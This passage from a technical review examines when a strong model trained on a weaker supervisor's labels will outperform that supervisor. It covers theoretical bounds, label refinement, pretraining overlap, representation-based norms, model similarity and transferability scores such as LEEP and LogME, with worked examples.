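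The more demanding assumption is that the student's representation can express the correct rule. Charikar and colleagues relax it by letting the best reachable predictor have a small error ε, but this adds a term to the error bound that shrinks only with the square root of ε. With ε = 0.01 and the figures above, their proof bounds the student's error at about 0.27 instead of 0.08, which is worse than the supervisor's error. A slightly inadequate representation is therefore enough to remove the guarantee that the student outperforms its supervisor, even with unlimited weakly labelled data.

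A student can also do worse than its supervisor by about as much as the two disagree. Charikar and colleagues found this in a simulation when they swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better representation. They found it again without the swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, because the larger model then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the bigger model is the stronger one on a task that pretraining barely covered.

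They also tried using the formula to choose among eight weak supervisors of different sizes on three chemistry datasets. They subtracted the disagreement from each supervisor's error and picked the supervisor with the lowest result.

| Dataset | Lowest predicted error | That student's actual error | Best student's actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
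| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The method picked the best student on two of the three datasets. But every prediction in the table was too low, and two were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues conclude that the penalty terms are not negligible. The formula seems more useful for ranking students than for predicting their error, and it requires correct labels to measure the supervisor's error.

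The result also doesn't cover classification, where a student's disagreement with its supervisor can either correct an error or introduce one. In the backdoor example, the student disagreed with 200 labels whether c was 0.8 or 0.4, but 150 of those disagreements were corrections in one case and only 67 in the other.

### Refining the labels instead

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about plain fine-tuning on weak labels. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different styles of answering, one of which is the target. The weak supervisor uses a distorted version of the target concept. For example, when they prompted Falcon-7B to answer like a pirate, it used the right style but named the wrong actor as the star of a film.

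In their mathematical model, the student can represent the supervisor's distorted rule exactly, so nothing forces it to disagree. Let η be the strength with which training holds the student to its original behaviour. Apart from a further term that is never negative, they prove that

student's error ≥ (1 / (1 + η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η / (1 + η))² × original model's squared bias

The student inherits all of the supervisor's bias at η = 0 and never learns the new concept at very high η. At η = 1, it keeps at least a quarter of each squared bias, so no setting removes both. More labels help only if the supervisor's errors are random noise that averages out.

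Their alternative is to refine the labels first. Before any fine-tuning, they prompt the strong model with several weakly labelled examples and have it answer new questions in the same way. They then fine-tune it on its own answers. The weak examples only have to indicate which concept is wanted. Under their assumptions, each additional example in the prompt multiplies the chance of using a wrong concept by e^(−ρ), where ρ is lower for weaker supervisors.

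This is encouraging only if the target concept is already in the mixture. If the strong model gives it a thousandth of the weight, the prompt needs about 6.9/ρ more examples to compensate. If the weight is zero, no number of examples is enough. The concept behind an unfamiliar task could have a small weight or none.

The table shows how GPT-4o-mini did on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, after learning from Llama-2-7B to talk like a pirate. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

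| Method | Content | Style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refined labels | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Training GPT-3.5-Turbo first, then using its labels | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Mixing weak labels with the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Only refinement did well on both measures. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak solutions often made it substantially worse than before training, while fine-tuning it on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization should count as a success only if the student beats the untrained strong model, which is a stricter test than beating the supervisor.

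Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that refined labels inherit the strong model's confusion about which concept the examples represent. If the model infers the right concept 90% of the time, 10% of the refined labels come from wrong concepts, however many questions it answers. Longer prompts can reduce the confusion but generally don't eliminate it. They also describe an idealised statistical procedure that would converge on the correct rule, but concede that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

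### What a forecaster can check before training

A small set of expert labels can sometimes rule out high expansion. Suppose experts identify 200 programs with backdoors and the supervisor misses 40 of them. The forecaster can rewrite each of those 40 in several ways that keep the backdoor, such as renaming functions or rearranging code, and run the supervisor on the new versions. If the supervisor catches at least one new version for only 12 of the 40, then about 30% of the mislabelled examples have a correctly labelled neighbour, and c can't be higher than that share. With only 40 programs, the estimate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and a wider range of rewrites might find more neighbours. Even so, 0.30 is well below the 0.57 needed for a guaranteed gain in the earlier example.

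A high share is weaker evidence, because some groups of programs may still expand poorly and the student may not be robust. The forecaster can partly check robustness by comparing the strong model's activations. Those for versions of the same backdoored program should be closer to one another than to those for harmless programs with similar names.

Measuring overlap density requires no expert labels, only the supervisor's confidence and a model's activations. It is best for comparing possible training sets, since nobody has found a density above which weak supervision reliably works. Disagreement between the student and the supervisor can be measured only after a student has been trained. A linear classifier on the strong model's frozen activations can substitute for a fully fine-tuned student and takes less compute to train, but experts still have to judge a sample of the disagreements to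 see whether the student or the supervisor is right.

Refinement is the easiest approach to test in advance. The forecaster can prompt the strong model with weakly labelled examples, then have experts grade a sample of its answers, the supervisor's labels, and the answers the model gives without the examples. If the refined answers are no better than the weak labels, there is little reason to fine-tune on them.

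Rewriting examples is harder to trust on an unfamiliar alignment task. Experts can usually tell whether renaming a function leaves a backdoor in place, but they may not know which changes to a complicated plan leave it equally dangerous to people. Misjudging a change would lead them to treat unrelated cases as neighbours and overestimate c.

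## How far weak-to-strong success depends on pretrained representations

The expansion and disagreement theories take the strong model's representation as given. But on an unfamiliar task, the representation is the most uncertain part, so a forecaster needs to know how good it must be for weak labels to work. Yao and colleagues test this most directly, using a mathematical model of pretraining and a study of 471 language-model checkpoints.

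### Pretraining as a head start

The mathematical model defines task-pretraining overlap as ρ, the agreement between v, the main direction of variation in the data, and v*, the direction that determines the answers. Each input is a list of d numbers, and λ is the extra variance along v. In the backdoor example, v would be whatever distinguishes programs most in the pretraining data, and v* would be how a program handles passwords.

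As a stand-in for pretraining, Yao and colleagues estimate v by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that needs no labels. PCA can't tell a direction from its opposite, so the weak labels are first needed to determine which of the two to use. For example, they might show that careless password handling is evidence for a backdoor rather than against one. The student starts from the estimated direction and adjusts it slightly after each weakly labelled example.

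A student without pretraining starts from a random direction, whose correlation with v* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that such a student makes essentially no progress on hard tasks, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d. Hard tasks here are those where the answer has no overall linear or quadratic trend to guide early training. The supervisor beats this student because it already has some correlation with v*.

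If pretraining puts the student close enough to v*, the pull towards the correct answer is stronger than the pull from the supervisor's mistakes. The student's expected squared distance from v* then satisfies, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows,

squared distance ≤ w × edge + (1 − w) × floor

The edge is the squared distance at the boundary of the region where this works. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks with each example. The floor depends on the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps, so extra weak labels eventually stop helping.

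For three example functions, the proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around v*, depending on the function. In simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

Part of the threshold in ρ that the simulations found reflects how close the student was to v* before training on weak labels. Yao and colleagues gave the supervisor a correlation of 0.5 with v*, which puts it at a distance of 1. A student with a correlation of 0.7 starts at a distance of 0.77, so it is ahead of its supervisor before this training begins. A run with ρ = 0.4 is more informative because that student started behind its supervisor, at about 1.10, and still overtook it when the learning rate was in the right range. When the learning rate was too high, even the students that started closest to v* ended with poor results.

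High overlap didn't help when λ was very small, because PCA couldn't distinguish v from the noise. Similarly, a feature might be exactly right for a task but vary too little in the pretraining data for the model to learn it.

### Checkpoints from two language models

To see whether real models behave this way, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as strong students, with weak labels from smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was reward modelling on two datasets, one comparing replies for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Each dataset provided 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for weak supervision and 4,000 for testing. They trained each student for one pass through the data, using five random seeds.

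Weak-to-strong performance was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose quickly and levelled off, with fluctuations that continued to the end of pretraining. For Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed at the first 15 checkpoints. These cover roughly the first 3% of pretraining, because 11 of them come from the first 512 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps and later checkpoints were saved every 1,000 steps.

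The researchers also used correct labels to train a linear probe on each checkpoint's last-layer activations, and compared the probe's accuracy with the student's. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measure accounts for.

| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
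| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four settings. The probe correlations cover only the first 50 checkpoints, which for Pythia include 11 from when training had barely begun. Almost any measure of quality would separate those 11 from later ones. In the setting with an R² of 0.90, the rank correlation was only 0.76, which suggests that the large early jump accounts for much of the fit. A forecaster will usually have a finished model, which is well into the plateau, and Yao and colleagues report no such correlation there.

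Part of the correlation may also come from the method. The main text describes a linear layer on top of a frozen model, while the appendix mentions fine-tuning. If the researchers froze the model, the student was itself a linear probe trained on weak labels, and its accuracy would naturally rise with that of a probe trained on correct labels.

The larger problem is that the study varies the amount of pretraining but not how far the task is from the pretraining data. An early checkpoint can hardly process English, whereas a finished model facing an unfamiliar alignment task can read the inputs and may lack only the rule, which might be a milder deficit. The study does show that network size alone isn't enough for weak-to-strong success, since every checkpoint of a model has the same number of parameters. But both datasets concern ordinary conversations, so the study can't show how much an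 unfamiliar task must overlap with the pretraining data. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PCA may not capture everything that pretraining does, and propose testing mathematics and programming next.

### Measuring what the supervisor can't pass on

A good representation helps only if the weak labels lead the student to use it. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compare the student's representations with its weak supervisor's to estimate how much performance the student will lose by learning from the supervisor's labels instead of correct ones.

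They start with n examples of the task and build a matrix P for each model. Multiplying a list of n answers by P gives the closest approximation that a linear predictor could produce from the model's main features. The matrix is

P = K(K + βI)⁻¹

Each entry of K is the inner product of two examples' representations, divided by n, and measures how similar those representations are. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. β represents regularisation, which reduces the trained model's reliance on faint features.

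If y is the list of correct answers, (I − P_w)y is the part that the weak model can't express. Multiplying by P_s keeps only what the strong model could have expressed. Xue and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions on the representations,

average squared gap between student and strong ceiling ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The correct answers y are unknown in practice, so the paper drops y and uses the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the worst case over all possible answers. The norm is 0 if the supervisor can express everything the strong model can. It is close to 1 if the strong model can express some pattern that the supervisor misses entirely.

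A low norm means that the student will fall little short of its ceiling, but not that it will outperform its supervisor. Suppose experts score programs for danger, and the correct score is 0.8 × names + 0.6 × passwords, where "names" measures how suspicious the function names are and "passwords" measures how suspiciously the program handles passwords. The two features are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The first two rows of the table use this example, ignoring regularisation. The third row uses a case from the paper in which the weak model has a blurred copy of the answer and the strong model has a clear one. Errors are average squared differences.

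| Weak model's features | Strong model's features | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Ceiling's error | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Names | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Names | Names and passwords | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Blurred answer | Clear answer | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.63 |

The first row has the best possible norm and no gain, because the student and its ceiling are no better than the supervisor. In the second row, the strong model represents everything it needs for a perfect score. But the weak labels depend only on names, and the student can reproduce them exactly, so it learns to give passwords no weight. More weak labels would only reinforce this. The gain appears in the third row, where the student's main feature can't express the blur in its supervisor's labels.

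In the full version of that third case, both models also have many faint, random features, which let the student memorise the weak labels almost perfectly. Its error on new examples still falls from 0.40 to 0.16, because the faint features take unrelated values there, so the memorised mistakes don't carry over. A student that agrees with its supervisor on every training example may therefore still avoid the supervisor's mistakes on new ones, so a forecaster should measure their disagreement on new examples.

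Xue and colleagues tested the norm in three settings, each with one strong model and many possible supervisors:

- 150 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, supervised a larger one on three chemistry datasets. They came in three sizes, with between 1 and 50 passes of pretraining.
- 22 embedding models, which convert text into vectors, supervised a stronger one on two sets of ethical questions.
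- 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Here the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, which the theory doesn't cover.

In all three settings, a lower norm went with a lower student error. The norm also tracked student error better than size did. Some of the smallest chemistry models made better supervisors than larger ones, probably because they had more pretraining, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller language models, the dimension of the activations correlated poorly with student error, but the norm still correlated strongly.

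The figures for Qwen-7B are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried up to 98 combinations of settings for the calculation on each dataset and reported the best. The worst combination still gave a correlation of around 0.6. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the students' errors, and hence the correct labels. On a new task, a forecaster would have to fix the settings in advance and accept a weaker correlation.

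All of these tests rank supervisors for a fixed task and a fixed strong model, so they don't show that weak-to-strong training is more likely to succeed on a task with a norm of 0.3 than on one with a norm of 0.6. The norm also doesn't indicate which pattern the supervisor is missing. It could be close to 1 because the weak model can't recognise poetry, which would be irrelevant to a forecast about backdoors.

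### When differences between the models help

Xue and colleagues favour a supervisor that covers the strong model's features, which seems to conflict with evidence that supervisors do better when they differ from their students. *Discrepancies are Virtue* gives a mathematical argument that such differences help. It assumes that both models have features that fit the task closely, but the supervisor learned from a limited number of noisy labels. The supervisor's mistakes are then mostly random and depend on its own features.

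The paper illustrates this with the task of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor uses the details of the car's design, while the student uses the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on quirks of design that have little to do with logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples. A student that used the same design details could copy the mistakes.

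Let a be the number of independent features the supervisor uses, b the number the student uses, s the number they effectively share, and N the number of weakly labelled examples. For the part of the error that comes from noise,

student's error / supervisor's error = [s + (b/N)(a − s)] / a

With a = 200, b = 100 and N = 1,000, the ratio is about 0.15 if the models share 10 features and 0.51 if they share 90. Adding weak labels shrinks only the second term, so with unlimited weak labels the ratios would be 0.05 and 0.45.

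Experiments agreed with the direction of the formula's predictions. One paired a fixed student with five different supervisors to estimate people's ages from photographs. PGR tended to be higher when the student shared a smaller proportion of the supervisor's features, and it rose when the researchers added noise to the original labels. In simulations where the noise was no larger than the error from the features, the student could fail to outperform its supervisor. The result therefore depends on the supervisor's mistakes being mostly noise. It also assumes that both representations suit the task, and a forecaster doesn't know whether they do when the task is unfamiliar.

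Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure difference by the models' answers instead of their features. Two accurate models will agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 70% of yes/no questions right and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If they instead agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer, so it also reflects their confidence.

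Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The less similar the supervisor and student were before weak-to-strong training, the more the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models. Similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement before this adjustment and 12% after it. Most of its apparent predictive power could therefore come from some students starting further behind their supervisors.

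The choice of baseline also affects the result, because a student can improve a lot on its own starting score just by catching up with its supervisor. On average, the strong model scored 75.1% before training, its supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the strong ceiling 86.3%. The student gained 7.4 points on its starting score but only 3.3 on its supervisor, a PGR of about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues also examined where the improvement came from. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, and 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They conclude that the student learned new things from its supervisor as well as using what it already knew. Some of the 42.2% may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model will differ on borderline questions. But if their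 conclusion is even partly right, a high PGR does not reflect elicitation alone, and the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit.

Much of the conflict between these results disappears because they concern features missing from different models. Xue and colleagues' norm measures what the strong student has and the supervisor lacks. The weak labels don't contain that knowledge, so the student may never learn to use it. *Discrepancies are Virtue* is about features that the supervisor has and the student lacks. The student can't easily copy mistakes that come from those features. The ideal supervisor would therefore express the correct answer fully, and its mistakes would come from features that the student can't represent.

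The formula with correct labels is consistent with this. If the weak model's features fit the task, (I − P_w)y is close to zero and the student loses little, however different the two models are otherwise. The label-free norm doesn't measure this fit, so relying on it may mean rejecting a good supervisor for lacking features that the task doesn't need. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure can mislead in the opposite direction, because two models can give very different answers when one of them represents the task badly. In that case, low similarity is no reason to expect weak-to-strong training to succeed.

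Models may also differ less from one another as they improve. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared models of similar ability, so the result doesn't directly measure how similar weak supervisors are to strong students, but it is a reason not to assume that the weak-to-strong gains seen with today's models will continue.

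### Bringing features forward

Fine-tuning can change the representation, which the theories above mostly treat as fixed. Burns and colleagues tested this on their language tasks by training linear probes with correct labels. A probe on the original strong model averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels instead, a new probe trained with correct labels reached 78%.

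Weak supervision closed about 60% of the gap between a probe on the original model and full fine-tuning. Although the weak labels contained mistakes, training on them made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations. Poor probe results on the original model don't rule out success, since fine-tuning may make a feature more accessible when the model at first represents it only in a complicated way.

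The 78% is the score of the second probe, which was trained on correct labels, not the weakly trained model's own score. A model can represent the right answer clearly and still give its supervisor's answer instead. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the student's can help explain why an attempt failed. If the probe does well, the feature is there but training on the weak labels didn't select it. If the probe also fails, better labels may not be enough.

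Burns and colleagues also tried making the relevant features more prominent without any labels. Before the usual weak-to-strong training, they trained the strong model to predict the text of the reward-modelling dataset, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This improved PGR by roughly 10 to 20%, even though the ceiling model used for comparison received the same extra training. The result fits their suspicion that base models don't represent comparisons of replies prominently.

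The improvement on reward modelling from training a model to predict unlabelled text is encouraging for unfamiliar tasks, because unlabelled examples are often much easier to collect than correct judgements. For example, a team could train a model on thousands of programs without knowing which contain backdoors. But text prediction strengthens features that help predict the text. It might make a model's representation of how a program handles passwords more prominent, because password handling affects the code that follows. It might help less with judging whether a plan would eventually harm someone, since that may have little effect on how the plan is worded. Chatbot replies are also close to ordinary writing, so the improvement on reward modelling may overstate how much the method would help on tasks less like the pretraining data.

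### Can weak supervision work without pretraining?

Some theoretical results appear to show that pretraining isn't necessary. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025), Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues study networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the final layer learns. The student has many more random features than its supervisor and sees only the supervisor's labels. The paper proves that the student can still outperform the supervisor if training stops early enough.

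A student can outperform its weak supervisor because a large network tends to learn broad, consistent patterns before the fine detail of its supervisor's mistakes. Yao and colleagues note that other proofs derive a similar gain from regularisation or from the student's greater capacity. None of these students had a relevant ability before training. A weak-to-strong gain therefore doesn't prove that the ability was latent, since the student may have learned the task from imperfect labels and still become better at it than its supervisor.

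Yao and colleagues reply that the two sets of results are complementary. They accept that weak-to-strong generalization is possible without pretraining in particular mathematical settings, but argue that large language models need pretraining in practice because they get stuck on complex tasks when trained from a random start. Their proof supports this only for hard tasks with limited examples. It doesn't rule out gains on tasks with a simple trend that an untrained network could learn.

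The early checkpoints are the main evidence for the claim about language models, and they are convincing. A 7-billion-parameter network with almost no pretraining has the same capacity as the finished model, yet it failed on both models' preference tasks. It is still unclear how much of the pretraining has to concern the task itself. General knowledge of language and code might be enough for some unfamiliar tasks, particularly if the task's rule combines features the model already has.

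Overlap between the task and the pretraining data is not enough for weak-to-strong success. The strong model in the second row of the danger-score example had every feature it needed but gained nothing, because its supervisor's labels did not indicate which one mattered. Overlap is also not strictly necessary, given the random-feature results. But complex tasks with a few thousand weak labels probably require some overlap in practice, and nobody has measured the minimum for a real language model.

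A forecaster can still learn something from a probe if experts can label a few hundred examples. If the probe clearly outperforms the weak supervisor, the strong model represents useful information that the supervisor lacks, and the main doubt is whether training on the weak labels will elicit it. A probe that performs at chance is harder to interpret, because the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model typically contain about 4,000 numbers, and 200 labels may be too few to find even a feature that is present. Running the same probe on a familiar task with equally few labels would help to show whether the feature is missing or the labels are too few. If the probe succeeds on the familiar task but fails on the new one, the forecaster should considerably lower the estimated chance of weak-to-strong success, but not to zero, because fine-tuning can use features that a linear probe misses.

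## Scoring transferability before any fine-tuning

A linear probe is one way to judge whether a pretrained model suits a task without fine-tuning it. Transferability estimators are scores with a similar purpose, developed mostly by computer-vision researchers who had too many pretrained models to fine-tune them all. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) notes that Hugging Face hosts more than 15,000 models for image classification alone. A researcher runs each candidate model on a labelled sample of the target task, computes a score from the results, and fine-tunes only the models with the best scores.

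### How the scores work

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start from a source model that already sorts inputs into classes of its own, such as a network trained on ImageNet's categories of photographs. LEEP stands for "log expected empirical prediction" and takes three steps:

1. Run the source model on each target example x and record the probability θ(x, z) that it gives to each source class z. The source classes don't have to make sense for the target task.
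2. Estimate how often each target label y goes with each source class. P(y | z) is the sum of θ(x, z) over the examples labelled y, divided by the sum over all examples.
3. Use these two sets of probabilities to predict each example's label, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one.

LEEP = (1/n) × sum over examples of ln [sum over z of P(correct label | z) × θ(x, z)]

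The score is at most 0, and closer to 0 is better. The table works through four examples with two source classes, A and B, and two possible sets of target labels.

| Example | Probability of A and B | Probability of correct label if labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 | Probability of correct label if labels are 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
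| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| LEEP | | −0.30 | −0.69 |

With labels 1, 1, 0, 0, the probability of label 1 is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85 given class A and 0.15 given class B. The first example's correct label gets probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. With labels 1, 0, 1, 0, the two conditional probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the source classes carry almost no information about the label. The score is about −0.69, roughly the same as guessing (ln 0.5).

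*Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (2019) introduced an older score, negative conditional entropy (NCE), for comparing two tasks that label the same inputs. NCE measures how uncertain the target label remains once the source label is known, with a minus sign so that higher is better. Nguyen and colleagues compute it using the source model's most probable class as the source label. In the example above, NCE is 0 for the first set of labels and −0.69 for the second.

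*PACTran* (2022) points out that LEEP behaves more like training error than like error on new examples, because it estimates P(y | z) and scores the predictions on the same data. LEEP also requires source classes, which a model pretrained on text prediction doesn't have in the usual sense. A variant called NLEEP clusters the model's activations and uses the clusters as the classes.

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the activations directly. It calculates how probable the target labels would be if a linear layer were added on top of the frozen model, averaged over all the weights that layer could have. This average, called the evidence, is high only if a good fit doesn't depend on a very particular choice of weights. Using only the best weights would be misleading, because with thousands of activations per example and a few hundred examples, some set of weights fits almost any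 labels.

Let F be a table with one row of D activations for each of n examples, and y the list of labels. Before seeing any labels, the method assumes that each weight is close to zero, with variance 1/α, and that labels differ from the layer's predictions by random noise with variance 1/β. The integral over all weights then has an exact solution:

ln evidence = (n/2) ln β + (D/2) ln α − (n/2) ln 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2)‖m‖² − ½ ln |A|

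where A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy

Here m is the most probable set of weights, so ‖Fm − y‖² measures how badly the layer fits the labels and ‖m‖² penalises large weights. The terms containing ln α and |A| together penalise flexibility. The algorithm chooses α and β to make the evidence as large as possible, by repeating three updates:

γ = sum of βσ / (α + βσ) over the eigenvalues σ of FᵀF

α = γ / ‖m‖²

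β = (n − γ) / ‖Fm − y‖²

γ is roughly the number of features that the labels justify using. The updates usually converge within three iterations, and LogME is the resulting log evidence divided by n. For a task with several classes, the method scores each class against the rest and averages the scores.

LogME separates the two sets of labels in the example more clearly than LEEP does. If the only feature is the probability of class A minus 0.5, and the labels are coded as +1 and −1, LogME is about −0.23 for the first set and −1.42 for the second, which is the same score a layer that ignored the feature would get.

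H-score also uses a model's activations. According to *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026), it is high when the activations differ a lot between classes and the features encode mostly different information. Both properties are calculated from covariance matrices, whose estimates become unreliable when there are many more activations than examples.

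### How well they predict fine-tuned accuracy

In an early test, Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes from CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, and found that LEEP's correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was above 0.94. The varying number of classes may explain part of this correlation, because tasks with more classes are harder and LEEP falls as the number of classes rises. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of test on four datasets and found that counting the classes did almost as well as LEEP, with an average rank correlation of 0.866 compared with 0.876. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.424.

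These rank correlations are versions of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.5 means the score orders about three in four pairs correctly. Most studies use a weighted version that gives more importance to the best models.

The scores were designed for choosing among models, and the evidence that they do this well is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues ranked nine ImageNet models for CIFAR100. LEEP did well when they retrained only the last layer, but neither LEEP nor the alternatives predicted accuracy well after full fine-tuning. Kaichao You and colleagues report that LogME's correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was at least about 0.5 on nine image datasets and often 0.7 or 0.8. LogME also ranked eight small language models in exactly the right order on three of seven language-understanding tasks. In one comparison,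 LogME took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning with a search over settings took about 45 hours.

*Feature Space Perturbation* (Khoba, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 11 image datasets, with a much wider spread of results. LogME's correlation ranged from 0.147 on flowers to 0.852 on CIFAR10. NLEEP's was 0.944 on a set of scenes and −0.449 on aircraft, where choosing models by its scores would have been worse than choosing at random. Fine-tuning only the last block of each network lowered NLEEP's average correlation from 0.569 to 0.417.

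Agostinelli and colleagues investigated why studies disagree about which score is best. They constructed 715,000 experiments by varying the target dataset, the pool of candidate models and the measure used to judge the scores. They then took pairs of experiments that differed in only one respect and measured how closely the two rankings of the scores agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

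| What changed | Choosing a source dataset for image segmentation | Choosing a network design for image classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

LogME was the best score in 56% of the segmentation experiments and NLEEP in only 4%. For classification, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. A 2025 survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, finds little consensus on which score is most reliable. The target dataset mattered most in both columns of the table, which is a problem for forecasting because the target will be new.

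You et al. found that LEEP and NCE scores correlated negatively with fine-tuned accuracy on a dataset of textures, whose classes are very different from ImageNet's, while LogME still did reasonably well. Scores based on source classes seem particularly likely to fail when those classes have little to do with the task.

Claßen and colleagues tested seven scores on eight sets of medical images and found low agreement with the fine-tuned rankings on every set. The scores also depended heavily on the sample. When the researchers drew five random samples of 5% of a breast-ultrasound dataset, or about 27 images each, LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first four times and last once. But the fine-tuned rankings were also unstable. The same blood-cell model came 3rd, 6th or 10th depending on which ultrasound images the researchers used for fine-tuning. Another model came second when judged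 by accuracy and eleventh when judged by a measure better suited to unequal classes. On some datasets, every model did almost perfectly, which left little to rank. The low agreement is therefore partly due to the fine-tuned rankings. The study is also an imperfect test of how the scores perform on tasks far from the pretraining data, because most of the candidate models had been trained on medical images.

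### Estimators for language models

Recent work on language models predicts how a model will change during training, rather than which model to pick. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. Their score predicts which other subjects will be affected when a model is fine-tuned on, say, mathematics:

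1. Run the model on the training questions with and without two worked solutions in the prompt, and find the 100 features that change most. These stand in for the features that fine-tuning will change.
2. Run the model on questions from another subject, with and without five worked solutions from that subject, and add up the squared changes in those 100 features.

The first step predicts surprisingly well which features will change. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on mathematics, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were among the 100 predicted. The score's correlation with the actual change in performance was above 0.75 for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen, it was 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on conversations about health.

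These correlations probably overstate how well the method works, because the mathematics results include only the subjects whose performance changed most and least. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger, and nobody could make that selection before training. The score also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. Nearly every subject got worse after the mathematics training, so in practice the score predicted side effects. It doesn't predict whether training will succeed on its target task, which is what a forecaster of elicitation wants to know. The correlation was low for reinforcement learning because the prompts no longer identified the right features. The test subjects were all ordinary academic fields, such as engineering, law and biology, so none was far from the pretraining data.

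Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, published in September 2026, train the model a little and see how it reacts. They make four copies of a model and give each one eight training steps on a different artificial task, such as rewriting symbols or chaining two rules. After each, they measure the change in five abilities: mathematics, code, science, reading and general text prediction. One version of their method then predicts the effect of training on a real task as a weighted sum:

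predicted change = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + a₃r₃ + a₄r₄

Each r lists the five changes caused by one artificial task. The weights come from other model families already trained on the real task. Another version allows any linear combination of the 20 measurements.

The test is unusually fair because the researchers fixed their predictions for two model families before seeing the results. The table shows the typical error, divided by how much the response varied among the families used for fitting. The comparison method uses only the model's current abilities.

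| Model | Current abilities only | Weighted sum | Any linear combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

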